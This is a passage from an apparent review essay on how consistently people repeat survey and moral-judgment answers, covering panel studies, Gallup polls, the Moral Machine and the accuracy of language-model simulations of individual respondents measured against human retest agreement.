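A retest is supposed to repeat the question under the same conditions, but conditions changed greatly between December and April. By April the borders and most shops were closed, and the news covered infectious disease all day. No comparison group answered the survey twice without a lockdown in between, so nobody can separate the lockdown's effect from changes that would have happened anyway over four months. (The researchers give the gap as six months, but December to April is closer to four.) Respondents may also have understood the wording differently the second time. Someone who read "deadly infections" in December might have pictured something rare and abstract,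 but in April would surely have thought of COVID-19.

Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the emergency did not make people care more about preventing deaths or less about the distant goal of eradication. The researchers suggest that daily death tolls had numbed people, and that public debate about a future vaccine had drawn attention to whether it would work. Either explanation could be true, but both were proposed after the results were known. In April, the 44% of respondents who had felt anxious or gloomy during the crisis gave more weight than others to certainty and to helping the poor. That comparison comes from a single wave, so it cannot show that anxiety changed anyone's priorities. A third survey after the pandemic would have helped show whether the new weights lasted.

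Luyten and Kessels do not report how often the 612 people repeated their individual choices. They also included a warm-up question identical to the last of the ten real ones, which would have measured consistency within a session, but they do not report that result either. Their study therefore provides good evidence about the group's weights but almost none about how consistent individuals were.

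### How the same weights can hide people who traded places

If half the respondents cared mostly about deaths and the other half mostly about eradication, and each half adopted the other's view four months later, the average weights and the spread around them would be unchanged. Even a model that allows weights to differ between people would show no change, unless it also estimated how closely each person's two sets of weights agree.

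How much could have gone unseen in Flanders? The spread of the weight on deaths, measured as a standard deviation between people, was 1.04 in December and 0.98 in April. If the spread is s both times and the correlation between people's first and second weights is ρ, then individual changes vary around the average change with a standard deviation of

s × √[2(1 − ρ)]

With s = 1, this is 0.45 if ρ is 0.9 and 1.18 if ρ is 0.3. In the second case, individual changes would typically be larger than the average weight in December, 0.92. The published averages and spreads fit both cases equally well.

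*Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation* (Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje, 2012) reports a German survey in which some people switched answers in one direction while others switched in the opposite direction. Residents of northern Hesse chose between programmes for developing wind power in their region. Programme A allowed the cheapest development. Programmes B and C restricted it, for example by keeping turbines further from homes or protecting a bird of prey called the red kite, and would add a surcharge to electricity bills. Eleven months later, 172 people answered the same five questions again, giving 860 pairs of answers.

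| | Chose A in 2009 | Chose B in 2009 | Chose C in 2009 | 2008 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A in 2008 | 203 | 69 | 49 | 321 |
| Chose B in 2008 | 51 | 180 | 73 | 304 |
| Chose C in 2008 | 45 | 68 | 122 | 235 |
| 2009 total | 299 | 317 | 244 | 860 |

People repeated 59% of their choices and changed the other 355. The totals for each programme changed much less, with Programme A losing 22 choices, B gaining 13 and C gaining 9. In Liebe and colleagues' table, a quarter of the answers switched between refusing and accepting a surcharge, 118 in one direction and 96 in the other. This seems to contradict their remark that respondents rarely made such a switch.

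Consistency varied from person to person. Twenty per cent of respondents repeated all five choices and 6% repeated none. If everyone had had the same 59% chance of repeating each choice, these figures would have been about 7% and 1%. Some of the difference may come from the questions, because people answered different sets and some sets were probably harder. The number of choices people repeated had no noteworthy association with concern with wind power since the first survey or with a change in personal finances, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys.

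The steady totals for A, B and C are also weaker evidence of stability than they seem. B and C stood for different wind farms in each question, so little can be learned from their totals about which kinds of wind farm people wanted. The fitted weights are more informative. Liebe and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that these were equal in the two years, even after allowing for answers being slightly less noisy the second time. For instance, the weight on having 110-metre turbines instead of 200-metre ones went from −0.10, which was not statistically significant, to −0.26, which was. Willingness to pay was mostly stable, however. When the researchers converted the weights into the amounts people would pay for each feature, only one amount differed significantly between the years.

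### Other retests that report both levels

The 2025 German study by Moolla and colleagues, in which 220 people judged how bad various health problems would be, is one of the few others to report figures for both individuals and the group. Xiong, Dalziel and colleagues (2022) also report both in *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-Y-3L Best-Worst Scaling Choices*. They surveyed 1,000 adolescents and 1,006 adults in Spain using best-worst scaling. Each question described a state of health in five respects, such as some difficulty walking and a lot of pain, and participants picked the best and the worst of the five. About three days later, 323 of the adolescents and 470 of the adults took the survey again.

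| Retest | Interval | Same person's answers | Group's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebe and colleagues, 172 people | 11 months | 59% of choices repeated | Shares moved by less than 3 points, but weights differed |
| Moolla and colleagues, 220 people | 2 weeks | ICC below 0.40 for 23 of 36 values | Averages moved by 0.004, compared with a mean value of 0.08 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 470 adults | 3 days | 57% of best and 53% of worst choices repeated | Correlations of 0.999 (best) and 0.986 (worst) |
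| Xiong and colleagues, 323 adolescents | 3 days | 57% of best and 51% of worst choices repeated | Correlations of 0.996 (best) and 0.993 (worst) |

The Spanish participants chose from five items, so they would have matched their earlier choice only about 20% of the time by chance, well below the observed 57%. The group correlations are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because they compare how often people picked each item in the two waves, and nearly any group would call "no pain" a good thing both times. A fairer test is whether the relative weight the group gave to pain, mobility and the other items changed. Xiong and colleagues found no significant changes in those weights.

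Individual consistency can also depend on how precise an answer people must give. In the survey by Moolla and colleagues, people said whether being dead would be better or worse than having the most severe level of every health problem. Of the 220 people, 186 gave the same answer both times (kappa 0.64). They then placed the option they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100, and the values calculated from those numbers showed almost no agreement between the two times (ICC 0.12).

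The same questions can also produce different consistency in different samples. *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, a study of cancer-related health problems, used one survey in two countries, and Xiong and colleagues report its kappas as 0.61 in Germany and 0.41 in France. Liebe and colleagues review three older health studies in which people repeated 76% to 87% of their choices after intervals of 11 days to four months, with no notable change in the group's weights. Each choice had only two options, so half would have matched by chance.

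These retests show how consistent the method's results are rather than how stable people's moral views are, because valuing states of health is different from judging what is right.

Choices about fairness may be more stable, at least when researchers combine several of them. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* followed 495 people for six months as they repeatedly decided how to divide money between themselves and someone else. The measure turns these decisions into one score for how much a person cares about the other's share. Scores appeared stable both for individuals (ICC = 0.78) and for the group, where the distribution did not differ significantly between waves (p = 0.57). But the score averages out some of the noise in single decisions, and how much people are willing to give may differ from how much they think they ought to give.

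### Dividing a public budget

Governments rarely fund one programme and abandon another entirely, so some surveys, which economists call budget games, ask people to set levels of public spending or taxation. In *The stability of stated preferences for public goods* (1989), de Groot and Pommer report that when people played a budget game again within a month, the correlation between their first and second answers was typically around 0.3. Neither respondents' social, economic and political characteristics nor the information provided in the survey explained the differences.

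The overall results of budget games were still fairly similar across countries and periods. De Groot and Pommer conclude that people largely answer from very general notions, such as "defence is bad, education and health care are good". If most people share these notions and keep them, that would explain why the average stays steady even though each person makes up the exact amounts on the day and gives different ones when asked again.

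A stable average may be of little use for deciding how much to spend. De Groot and Pommer found that people's answers often had no relation to what governments were spending. If so, a public that wants more money for schools might go on saying so after the budget had doubled. The evidence for stability is also indirect, because it comes from similar results in different countries rather than from retesting one population. The correlation of 0.3 may partly reflect consensus, which lowers correlations even when individuals' answers are fairly steady.

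Skedgel and colleagues randomly assigned people either to divide a budget between two health programmes using a slider or to pick one of the programmes. Each group saw one pair of programmes again later in the same session. Of those who picked, 96% made the same choice again, compared with 79% of those who split the budget, who either favoured the same programme again or divided the money equally both times.

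That 17-point gap exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the two groups repeated different pairs. On the pickers' pair, 95% of people preferred the same programme the first time, compared with 77% on the splitters' pair. With those proportions, first and second answers would match by chance about 90% of the time for the pickers and a little over 60% for the splitters. The researchers acknowledge this and say an evenly balanced pair would have been a better test.

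The two methods also produced different group weights. The number of patients treated mattered to people who split the budget but had no detectable effect on those who picked one programme. Skedgel and colleagues suggest that the slider drew attention to this number, which changed on the screen as people moved it. This is only a possibility, because the groups saw different questions. If the slider did have this effect, a survey's weights could stay the same from year to year partly because its layout did.

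### Who comes back for the second survey

Some direct evidence suggests that people who return for a retest are steadier than those who drop out. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, a study of attitudes to food technology, found that those who opted into its retest had made more consistent choices in the initial survey.

The Flemish results show signs of the same thing. In December, the 612 people who would later return had weights 16% to 26% higher than the full sample's on five of the six features. The weight on the sixth, short illnesses, is rounded too coarsely to compare. Uniformly higher weights usually mean less noisy choices, and the returners had also passed the quality checks twice. But separately fitted models can differ in scale for technical reasons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

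A recent Australian study deliberately selected for stability. Vo, Woode and Chen (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, asked members of the public twice, six months apart, about the importance of 20 features of AI in healthcare. The most important in both waves were that AI systems cause no harm, are accurate and protect privacy. Letting the industry regulate itself and knowing who funded a system were among the least important. The researchers describe the agreement between waves as good, based on an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), but their conference abstract does not give its value.

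However, the analysis includes only the 316 people who reported that their attitudes towards AI had not changed. This is a sensible way to test whether a questionnaire gives the same results when attitudes stay the same. But because it leaves out people who said they had changed their minds, it cannot show whether the Australian public's priorities for AI lasted six months. The top and bottom of the list were stable, but individuals may still have changed which items they put there.

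### When a test finds no difference

Most of these studies treat the absence of a significant change as evidence that the group was stable, even though a small study can miss a real change. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* repeated one question within a survey about care during pregnancy. Only 57.9% of the answers matched, but the shares choosing each option did not differ significantly (p = 0.415). The share rejecting both packages of care still rose from 3.9% to 7.9%, so the result is compatible with either no real change or a doubling in refusals.

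To show that a group is stable, researchers should decide in advance how large a change would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. The Spanish study allows the second step. Xiong and colleagues measured the importance of each health problem relative to being worried, sad or unhappy. For adults, the 95% confidence intervals for all four changes lie between −0.17 and 0.17. For adolescents, the importance of pain fell from 1.72 to 1.56, with an interval from a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.07. If 0.2 is the smallest change that matters, the adults' weights were stable, while the adolescents' may or may not have been. Reporting "no significant difference" for both groups hides this difference in how much the data can rule out.

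For the 612 people in Flanders, too, the lack of a significant result does not mean that the weights for eradication and certainty were stable, since both rose by 15%. The larger rises among all respondents may be partly due to a change in who was answering, since people who answered both times made up 37% of the December sample and 54% of the April one.

*Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* describes a planned survey with no retest. It asks how many patients in one age group would have to benefit to match a benefit to 100 patients in another. The team argues that decision makers care less about whether each respondent is consistent than about whether repeating the study would give the same overall findings. It plans to bootstrap the results, which means drawing many random samples from the answers collected and recalculating the averages each time.

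A bootstrap estimates how much the findings depend on who happened to take part and on random variation in their answers. But it resamples answers given on a single occasion, so it cannot detect a later shift of many people in the same direction. Resampling the December answers in Flanders would not have shown that the weight on preventing deaths was about to fall by almost a third.

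## Opinion panels and mass surveys of moral views

Most opinion polls question a new sample each time, so they can show only whether the group's overall answer has stayed the same. A panel questions the same people again, so it can also measure how stable each person's answers are. Panels are expensive and lose members between waves, so the longest records of moral opinion come from ordinary polls, while the evidence about individuals comes mostly from a few panels on politics.

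### Converse and the people without opinions

The best-known panel evidence comes from interviews with American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse found that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical policy question in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Some of the steadiest answers were to the questions closest to morality, on school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing. Converse attributed this steadiness to people's feelings about a visible group, not to morality. Answers were least steady on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity.

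Converse was more struck that answers from 1956 predicted answers in 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. He concluded that on each question the public contains a core of people who never change their opinion, while almost everyone else has no opinion and answers at random. The answers about government and business fitted this model almost perfectly. Answers to the other questions fitted somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

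If a share c of the public holds firm views and the rest choose between two sides at random, with equal odds each time, the share who give the same answer twice is c + (1 − c)/2. If 13 people in 20 give the same answer twice, c is 30%. Even three identical answers would then be weak evidence of a firm view, because a quarter of those answering at random, or 17.5% of the public, would also give the same answer three times. They would make up over a third of everyone who did.

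Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, modeled each answer as a real opinion plus an error caused by vague questions and response options. When he applied his estimate of this error to Converse's findings, it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

This kind of model also explains how the correlation between answers can stay the same as the time between interviews grows. Suppose opinions never change, differences of opinion account for 40% of the variance in answers, and the rest is new error at each interview. Answers from any two interviews will then have a correlation of 0.4, whether the interviews are two years apart or four.

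Three interviews are too few to choose between these accounts. If everyone has a real opinion but expresses it only 77.4% of the time, 65% of people will take the same side twice, just as they would if 30% had firm views and 70% answered at random. On both accounts, 47.5% of people take the same side three times running. When the two sides are evenly matched, every other sequence of three yes-or-no answers is also as likely on one account as on the other. A longer series would distinguish them. Over ten interviews, 30% of people would take the same side every time on Converse's account, compared with 8% if everyone were equally unsteady.

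The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues has series of that length. On its most divisive pair, some participants never changed their answer, a few answered almost at random, and the rest fell in between. However, they were choosing between two imaginary patients rather than giving an opinion on a political issue.

The dispute is over whether the errors come from the questions or from the people answering them. Converse argued that a question cannot simply be unreliable if some people answer it steadily. He found that when people had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews, their answers on it were nearly as stable as party loyalty, the most stable answer in the survey. Achen, however, found only slight differences in how well various parts of the population understood the questions. He also noted that Converse had to reword his survey for members of Congress because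 the simple wording made the questions hard to answer. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members would repeat their positions, but he inferred this from how closely their survey answers matched their votes, not from asking them again.

To reduce the error in individual answers, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same subject. They found that stable opinions were widespread. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reports similar stability in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, using a statistical model that separates what a person's answers on a subject have in common from the error in each one. As with sacrificial dilemmas, though, a person's average can stay steady while her individual answers change. These studies are therefore good evidence that people have lasting leanings on broad subjects,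 but not that a given person would give the same answer about a particular policy if asked again. Other political scientists still estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues, a range that includes the 30% implied by Converse's model.

### The same question within minutes

Some political scientists explain unstable answers as a mix of missing opinions and bad questions. They argue that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever is most on their mind at the time. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Theory of Survey Response*, point out that two interviews are not enough to distinguish random fluctuation from systematic change, but that panels with three and five waves suggest almost all of the instability is random.

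Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, blame neither the respondents nor the questions. They begin with a problem that affects every retest. The delay must be long enough for people to forget the first question, but short enough that nothing relevant happens in the meantime. A long delay also gives less steady respondents time to drop out.

They solved this by repeating a question within a single survey, after several similar questions had made it hard to remember. Most questions were a choice between two options described by a list of features, like the kidney pairs but about policies or political candidates. In an earlier series of surveys with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time. For comparison, Jenke and King used a 1948 panel in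 which people gave their choice of candidate twice, a month apart. Allowing for those who dropped out, between 11% and 33% had changed their answer.

Jenke and King tested whether clearer wording would reduce the instability. They took four questions whose wording a national election survey had later improved and randomly assigned people to the old or new version. Instability rose slightly on two questions and fell slightly on the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Asking the same lead-in question immediately before both showings, so that similar considerations would be in people's minds each time, did not make answers more stable either. They attribute a large part of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", or randomness in human choice itself.

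Four small tests could miss a modest benefit from better wording. When options are described at random, some choices will be close, so part of this randomness may be the same wavering that Boerstler and colleagues found on difficult kidney pairs. The 23% rate within minutes is slightly higher than the 20% of people who reversed on the Gas dilemma after a week, and the 19% expected for two answers to the most divisive kidney pair over two weeks. If political choices change this often within minutes, a change of mood, a news story or a new argument may not be needed to explain many reversals of moral judgments.

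### Lasting changes and settled positions

Researchers have since used Converse's comparison of recent and older answers to test how people change their minds. If people return to a settled position after each fluctuation, an old answer should predict their next one as well as a recent answer does. If their views change and stay changed, the recent answer should predict it better.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020) applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed panels three times between 2006 and 2014. The results varied between questions, but they fitted the idea that people hold settled positions better than the idea that people update their views lastingly. Most of the observed change was short-lived or measurement error. This agrees with Rehren's finding that people's ratings of dilemmas tended to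 move back after a change. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

### Attitudes that people regard as moral

Moral views might be steadier than other opinions, since people often treat them as facts rather than preferences. Two American psychologists tested this in five studies on 19 topics, published in 2020. They asked people how favourable they were towards each topic and how far that attitude reflected their moral beliefs, then asked for the attitudes again between two days and two months later.

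The last two columns of the table show how many points higher the second rating was for each extra point on the first. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between people's first ratings carried over in full to the second. "Less moral" and "more moral" refer to attitudes one standard deviation below and above the average in how moral people considered them to be.

| Topics | People who answered twice | Average delay | Slope, less moral | Slope, more moral |
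|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 454 | 58 days | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Obama, Muslims, football, fast food, coffee | 148 | 23 days | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gun control, immigration reform, police officers, gambling, organic food | 136 | 5 days | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Trump, vegetarianism, genetically modified food, recycling, Walmart | 85 | 18 days | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Same-sex marriage, affirmative action, marijuana legalisation | 572 | 30 days | 0.79 | 0.88 |

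When the researchers combined the studies, the slope was 0.73 for attitudes people considered less a matter of morality and 0.85 for those they considered more so. This link remained after the researchers allowed for certainty, mixed feelings and other signs of a strong attitude, except in the alcohol study, where it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). Certainty could otherwise explain the result, because people tend to be more certain of attitudes they consider moral.

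People's attitudes were steadier when they saw them as moral, and this link was about as strong on topics that few people moralised as on topics that many did. A researcher therefore cannot assume that someone's answers about gun control will be steady just because many people see it as a moral issue. Someone who opposes gun control for practical reasons may waver more than someone who objects to fast food on principle.

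The slopes don't prove that moralised attitudes fluctuate less. If views on a topic are more widely spread among people who moralise it, the same amount of fluctuation will produce a higher slope and a higher intraclass correlation. With equal random error, a spread about 1.45 times as large would be enough to raise a slope from 0.73 to 0.85. Comparing how far people's ratings moved would help to settle this.

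Dropout also affected the largest study, where people with more mixed feelings were less likely to complete the second survey. Attitudes in the full sample were therefore probably less stable than among those who returned. An attitude towards Walmart is also not a moral judgment about a particular case, even if the person holds it for moral reasons.

### A steady public

Opinion looks much more stable in polls that draw new samples than in panels. In *The Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro examined American polls from the 1930s to 1990. They found 1,128 policy questions that the same polling organisation had asked at least twice in identical words, and counted a shift of at least six percentage points as a change. By this standard, opinion did not change on 58% of the questions. Where it did, the change was less than 10 points in nearly half of the cases.

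The finding depends partly on the threshold. In *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, Barabas objects that a fixed six-point rule ignores each poll's sample size and the distribution of answers. With two simple random samples of 1,500 people and an evenly split question, a difference of 3.6 points is statistically significant. If 90% of people agree, 2.1 points is enough. With samples of 500, a six-point difference could be due to chance. The rule misses some real changes in large polls and may count noise as change in small ones. It would also count a shift from 52% to 47% as stability, although the majority reverses.

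*Public Opinion, Attitude Stability, and Education Policy* observes that Page and Shapiro's steady public is compatible with Converse's unsteady individuals. Converse's model produces both almost automatically. Suppose that 30% of people have firm views, which divide 60 to 40 in favour of a policy, and that the other 70% choose by coin toss. Support will be about 53% in every large poll, because about half of the coin tossers will land on each side.

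Random answers can also make public opinion look more stable than the views of people who hold firm opinions. In a poll where 30% of respondents have firm views and the rest split evenly at random, support among the first group could fall from 60% to 45%. Most of that group would then oppose the policy, but overall support would fall by only 4.5 points, to 48.5%, which is too small to count as a change under Page and Shapiro's threshold. Under Achen's model, too, random error pulls results towards the middle and makes real shifts look smaller. Stable poll results may therefore reflect steady convictions, or many answers that carry little information.

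### A quarter-century of moral opinion

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans every May since 2001 whether various behaviours are morally acceptable or morally wrong. These questions are closer to moral judgments than those in most political polls, although they concern general practices rather than described cases. The share who consider gay or lesbian relations acceptable rose from 38% in 2002 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 62% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

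An analyst who compared each poll only with the previous one would have found hardly any clear change during a 33-point rise. Over the 25 intervals between polls, the average change, up or down, was 2.8 points, and the largest was a 7-point fall between 2022 and 2023. About 750 people answered the question in 2026, with a margin of error of 5 points. If earlier polls were similar, the difference between two consecutive polls has a margin of about 7 points.

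Changes in question wording explain little of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations. Gallup asked about "homosexual behavior" until 2004 and "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008 before adopting the present wording. The share who found such relations acceptable was 48% just before the last change and 49% just after, and it rose another 22 points under the new wording.

Overall opinion can also change over the long run without anybody changing their mind, because young adults join the population and older ones die. In 2026, 81% of people aged 18 to 34 considered gay or lesbian relations acceptable, compared with 48% of those aged 55 or over. If a third of all adults had been replaced by people 33 points more accepting, overall acceptance would have risen by 11 points. This rough estimate suggests that many people changed their views and kept the new ones for years.

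The share of Americans who find the death penalty morally acceptable fell from a peak of 71% in 2006 to 52% by 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026).

Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours fell significantly between 2025 and 2026. The table compares some of the results with earlier figures from Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*.

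| Behaviour | Acceptable in 2025 | Acceptable in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 90% | 83% |
| Divorce | 75% | 74% |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 67% | 58% |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 64% | 62% |
| Gambling | 63% | 57% |
| Death penalty | 56% | 52% |
| Abortion | 49% | 49% |

The five declines may be the start of a lasting change, but they are not independent evidence of one. Each question went to about three quarters of the same 1,001 people, so an unusually disapproving sample would have lowered several results at once. Another low reading in 2027, from new respondents, would be more persuasive than a decline for a sixth behaviour in the same poll.

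A steady total can hide larger changes within groups. Acceptance of divorce fell by one point overall, but Gallup found that it dropped by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans. These estimates are imprecise because each party group contained only a few hundred people, and some people who called themselves Republicans in one year may have called themselves independents in the other.

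### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), the largest survey of moral choices for AI, covered far more people than any Gallup poll. Visitors to its website decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill, choosing, for example, between an elderly pedestrian and a child, or between the car's passengers and people crossing against the light. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Others have since used the data to design voting systems for such cars.

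The scenarios varied features such as the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much it changed the chance of being spared, averaged over the other features. The strongest tendencies were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The strength of these tendencies varied by country, and the preference for sparing the young, for example, was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

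With so many decisions, random error in the overall figures is tiny. However, the visitors were volunteers, and many were young, educated men, so the results may not match the choices of the public as a whole. The published analysis compares features and countries, not the same person's answers on two occasions, so it does not show how steady the visitors' judgments were. If new samples produced the same pattern, that would be good evidence that the group's answer is repeatable, but it would not show whether individuals give the same answers when asked again.

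The averages also depend on which answers the survey allows. In the original experiment, visitors had to choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed new samples and also let people answer that the car should treat the lives equally. Large majorities wanted it to ignore age, sex and status. A preference for sparing the young could therefore appear every time the original survey is repeated, even if most of the people who expressed it would rather the car ignored age.

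## People's own consistency as a yardstick for AI predictions

No model can predict a person's moral judgments perfectly if the person does not repeat them. Correctly predicting 80% of someone's choices between kidney patients would be a poor result if she always chose the same way, but close to the best possible if she departed from her usual choice 15% of the time. For this reason, some of the extra errors that the kidney models made for unsteady participants were unavoidable. Researchers who use AI to simulate particular people therefore sometimes ask the real people the same questions twice and compare the model's accuracy with how often people repeat their answers.

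### The retest ceiling

The retest ceiling is the highest accuracy any model can reach in predicting answers that people do not reliably repeat. For example, a participant might have a response stability of 86.4% on the choice between Patients A and B, the average for that pair, with each answer independent of the others. A model given her usual choice, but no information about what makes her depart from it on a given day, does best by always predicting that choice, which will be right 86.4% of the time.

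Her own earlier answer is a worse guide, because it is sometimes the unusual one. Two of her answers differ 23.5% of the time, as calculated earlier, so they agree only 76.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this kind of agreement and report

normalized accuracy = model's accuracy / people's retest agreement

The best possible model of this participant would be right 86.4% of the time, for a score of 0.864/0.765, or 113%. A model that scored 100% would be right only 76.5% of the time, ten points below that maximum. The best possible score is highest, at 121%, for someone with a stability of 71%. It is 100% for people who never change their answer and for people who answer by coin toss.

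Retest agreement alone does not determine the ceiling, the highest accuracy a model can reach. If 76.5% of answers match, everyone may give their usual answer 86.4% of the time, and a model could be right that often. Or 53% of people may never change their answer while the rest answer at random, which would limit any model to 76.5%. With two options and independent answers, a retest agreement of A puts the ceiling between A and ½[1 + √(2A − 1)]. Narrowing that range takes more than two answers per person, which the kidney studies have. On the pair above, the spread of stability among participants implies that a perfect model would match about 81% of answers, or 107% of the retest agreement.

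Real answers are not always independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it for that reason alone, which makes them look more predictable than they are. Lasting changes of mind lower retest agreement instead. They don't count against a model that researchers score on the first set of answers, so they raise its normalized accuracy.

### Simulated survey respondents

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared how well a language model predicted people's answers with how consistently people repeated them. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, among other tests, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model and instructed it to answer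 as that person would. The model matched 68.85% of people's first answers, while people themselves repeated 81.25%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues dropped 27 questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, since a model could simply look up the answers. They also used a newer model and gave it each person's other survey answers along with the interview. Accuracy on the remaining 150 questions was 72.8%, against 79.5% for people's own retest, and normalized accuracy rose to 0.92. (Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.)

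Even crude predictions score well above zero, so a score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds. On 132 of the questions, predicting the sample's most common answer for everybody would have been right 57.2% of the time, a normalized accuracy of 0.73. The simulations were right 71.8% of the time, which is about two thirds of the way from that baseline to the 78.8% of answers that people themselves repeated when asked again. The true ceiling may be higher than 78.8%.

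Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building and testing similar simulations. They asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions in three waves, then repeated 88 of them two to four weeks after people first answered. Each "digital twin" was a language model given one person's answers to the other questions.

| | People's own retest | Digital twins | Random guessing |
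|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 71.7% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy divided by retest accuracy | 100% | 88% | 72% |
| Share of the gap between guessing and retest | 100% | 56% | 0% |

Random guessing does so well because the measure gives partial credit. On a seven-point scale, predicting 6 when someone answered 5 counts as 83% accurate.

The twins did worse on new material. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with people from the same panel, covering 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only a person's demographic details and 73.4% for one given no information about the person. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20.

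Peng and colleagues compared the twins with guessing and with these simpler models, but not with a retest of the new questions. Even so, human inconsistency is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.20. The best possible predictor of a single noisy answer correlates with it at the square root of the retest correlation. For the sacrificial dilemmas, where the retest correlation was 0.66, that limit would be 0.81. For the limit to be 0.20, the retest correlation would have to be 0.04, which means people's first answers would barely predict their second.

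A few inconsistent people can inflate an average of normalized correlations. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulated personality profiles had a correlation of 0.86 with people's real ones, and people's retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, but the paper's normalized value is 1.00, probably because the researchers divided separately for each person and then averaged the results. With that method, someone with a simulated correlation of 0.8 but a retest correlation of only 0.2 would count as 4. The revision also reports a standard correction for unreliability, which gives 0.88.

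Despite these problems, a retest can keep researchers from mistaking people's inconsistency for bias in a model. The combined simulations were 5.2 points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst, but people's own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent groups. The simulations were least accurate for people who had not finished high school and for the poorest households, and these people's own answers also changed the most.

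### How well the models predicted moral attitudes

Thirty of the 150 survey questions concern social and moral attitudes. Kappa is more informative than accuracy here because it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Predictor of people's first answers | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 79% | 0.62 |
| Simulation with interview and survey answers | 69% | 0.40 |
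| Simulation with survey answers only | 68% | 0.37 |
| Simulation with interview only | 65% | 0.27 |
| Simulation with demographic details only | 61% | 0.16 |

The best simulation reached 87% of people's own accuracy but only 65% of their kappa. Interviews helped less than survey answers, probably because people seldom mentioned social or moral questions when talking about their lives. In a sample of 200 transcripts, people stated their answer to such a question only 1% of the time, and stated or implied it 24% of the time. Developers who want to predict a person's moral judgments may learn more from that person's other moral judgments than from an interview about their life.

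People's answers about abortion, sex and suicide were among the steadiest in the survey. Their retest correlations averaged about 0.90, compared with 0.81 across the 131 questions in that analysis. These are estimates of the correlation between underlying opinions, which tend to be higher than correlations between the answers themselves. Wide disagreement on such subjects would also raise the correlations, even if individuals changed their answers as much as on other questions.

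Twin-2K-500 contains no retest of a moral dilemma. The closest questions are about whether a doctor was right to operate, and whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. Neither project tested people or models on anything like Gas or the kidney pairs, so we don't know how close a language model could come to the retest ceiling on those cases.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

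Imagine that 55 of 100 people favour Patient B and 45 favour Patient A. A model that labels a random 55 of them as B supporters and the rest as A supporters gets the group's split right, but labels only about half of the individuals correctly. Another model correctly labels every A supporter but mistakes ten B supporters for A supporters, so it is right about 90 people but wrongly predicts that A will win by 55 to 45.

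Errors about individuals do little harm to a group forecast if they cancel out, but even small errors can reverse the forecast if they go in the same direction. Park and colleagues show both patterns in real data by comparing the simulations with the public 2022 General Social Survey, whose respondents were not the people simulated. In the table, the distance between two sets of answers is the share of people who would have to change their answer to make the group totals match, averaged over 132 questions.

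| Source of the prediction | Individual answers matched | Distance from the group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same people two weeks later | 78.8% | 2.0 points |
| Simulation with interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 10.6 points |
| Simulation with demographic details only | 58.6% | 24.4 points |
| Public survey (its most common answer, for individuals) | 56.3% | 7.1 points |

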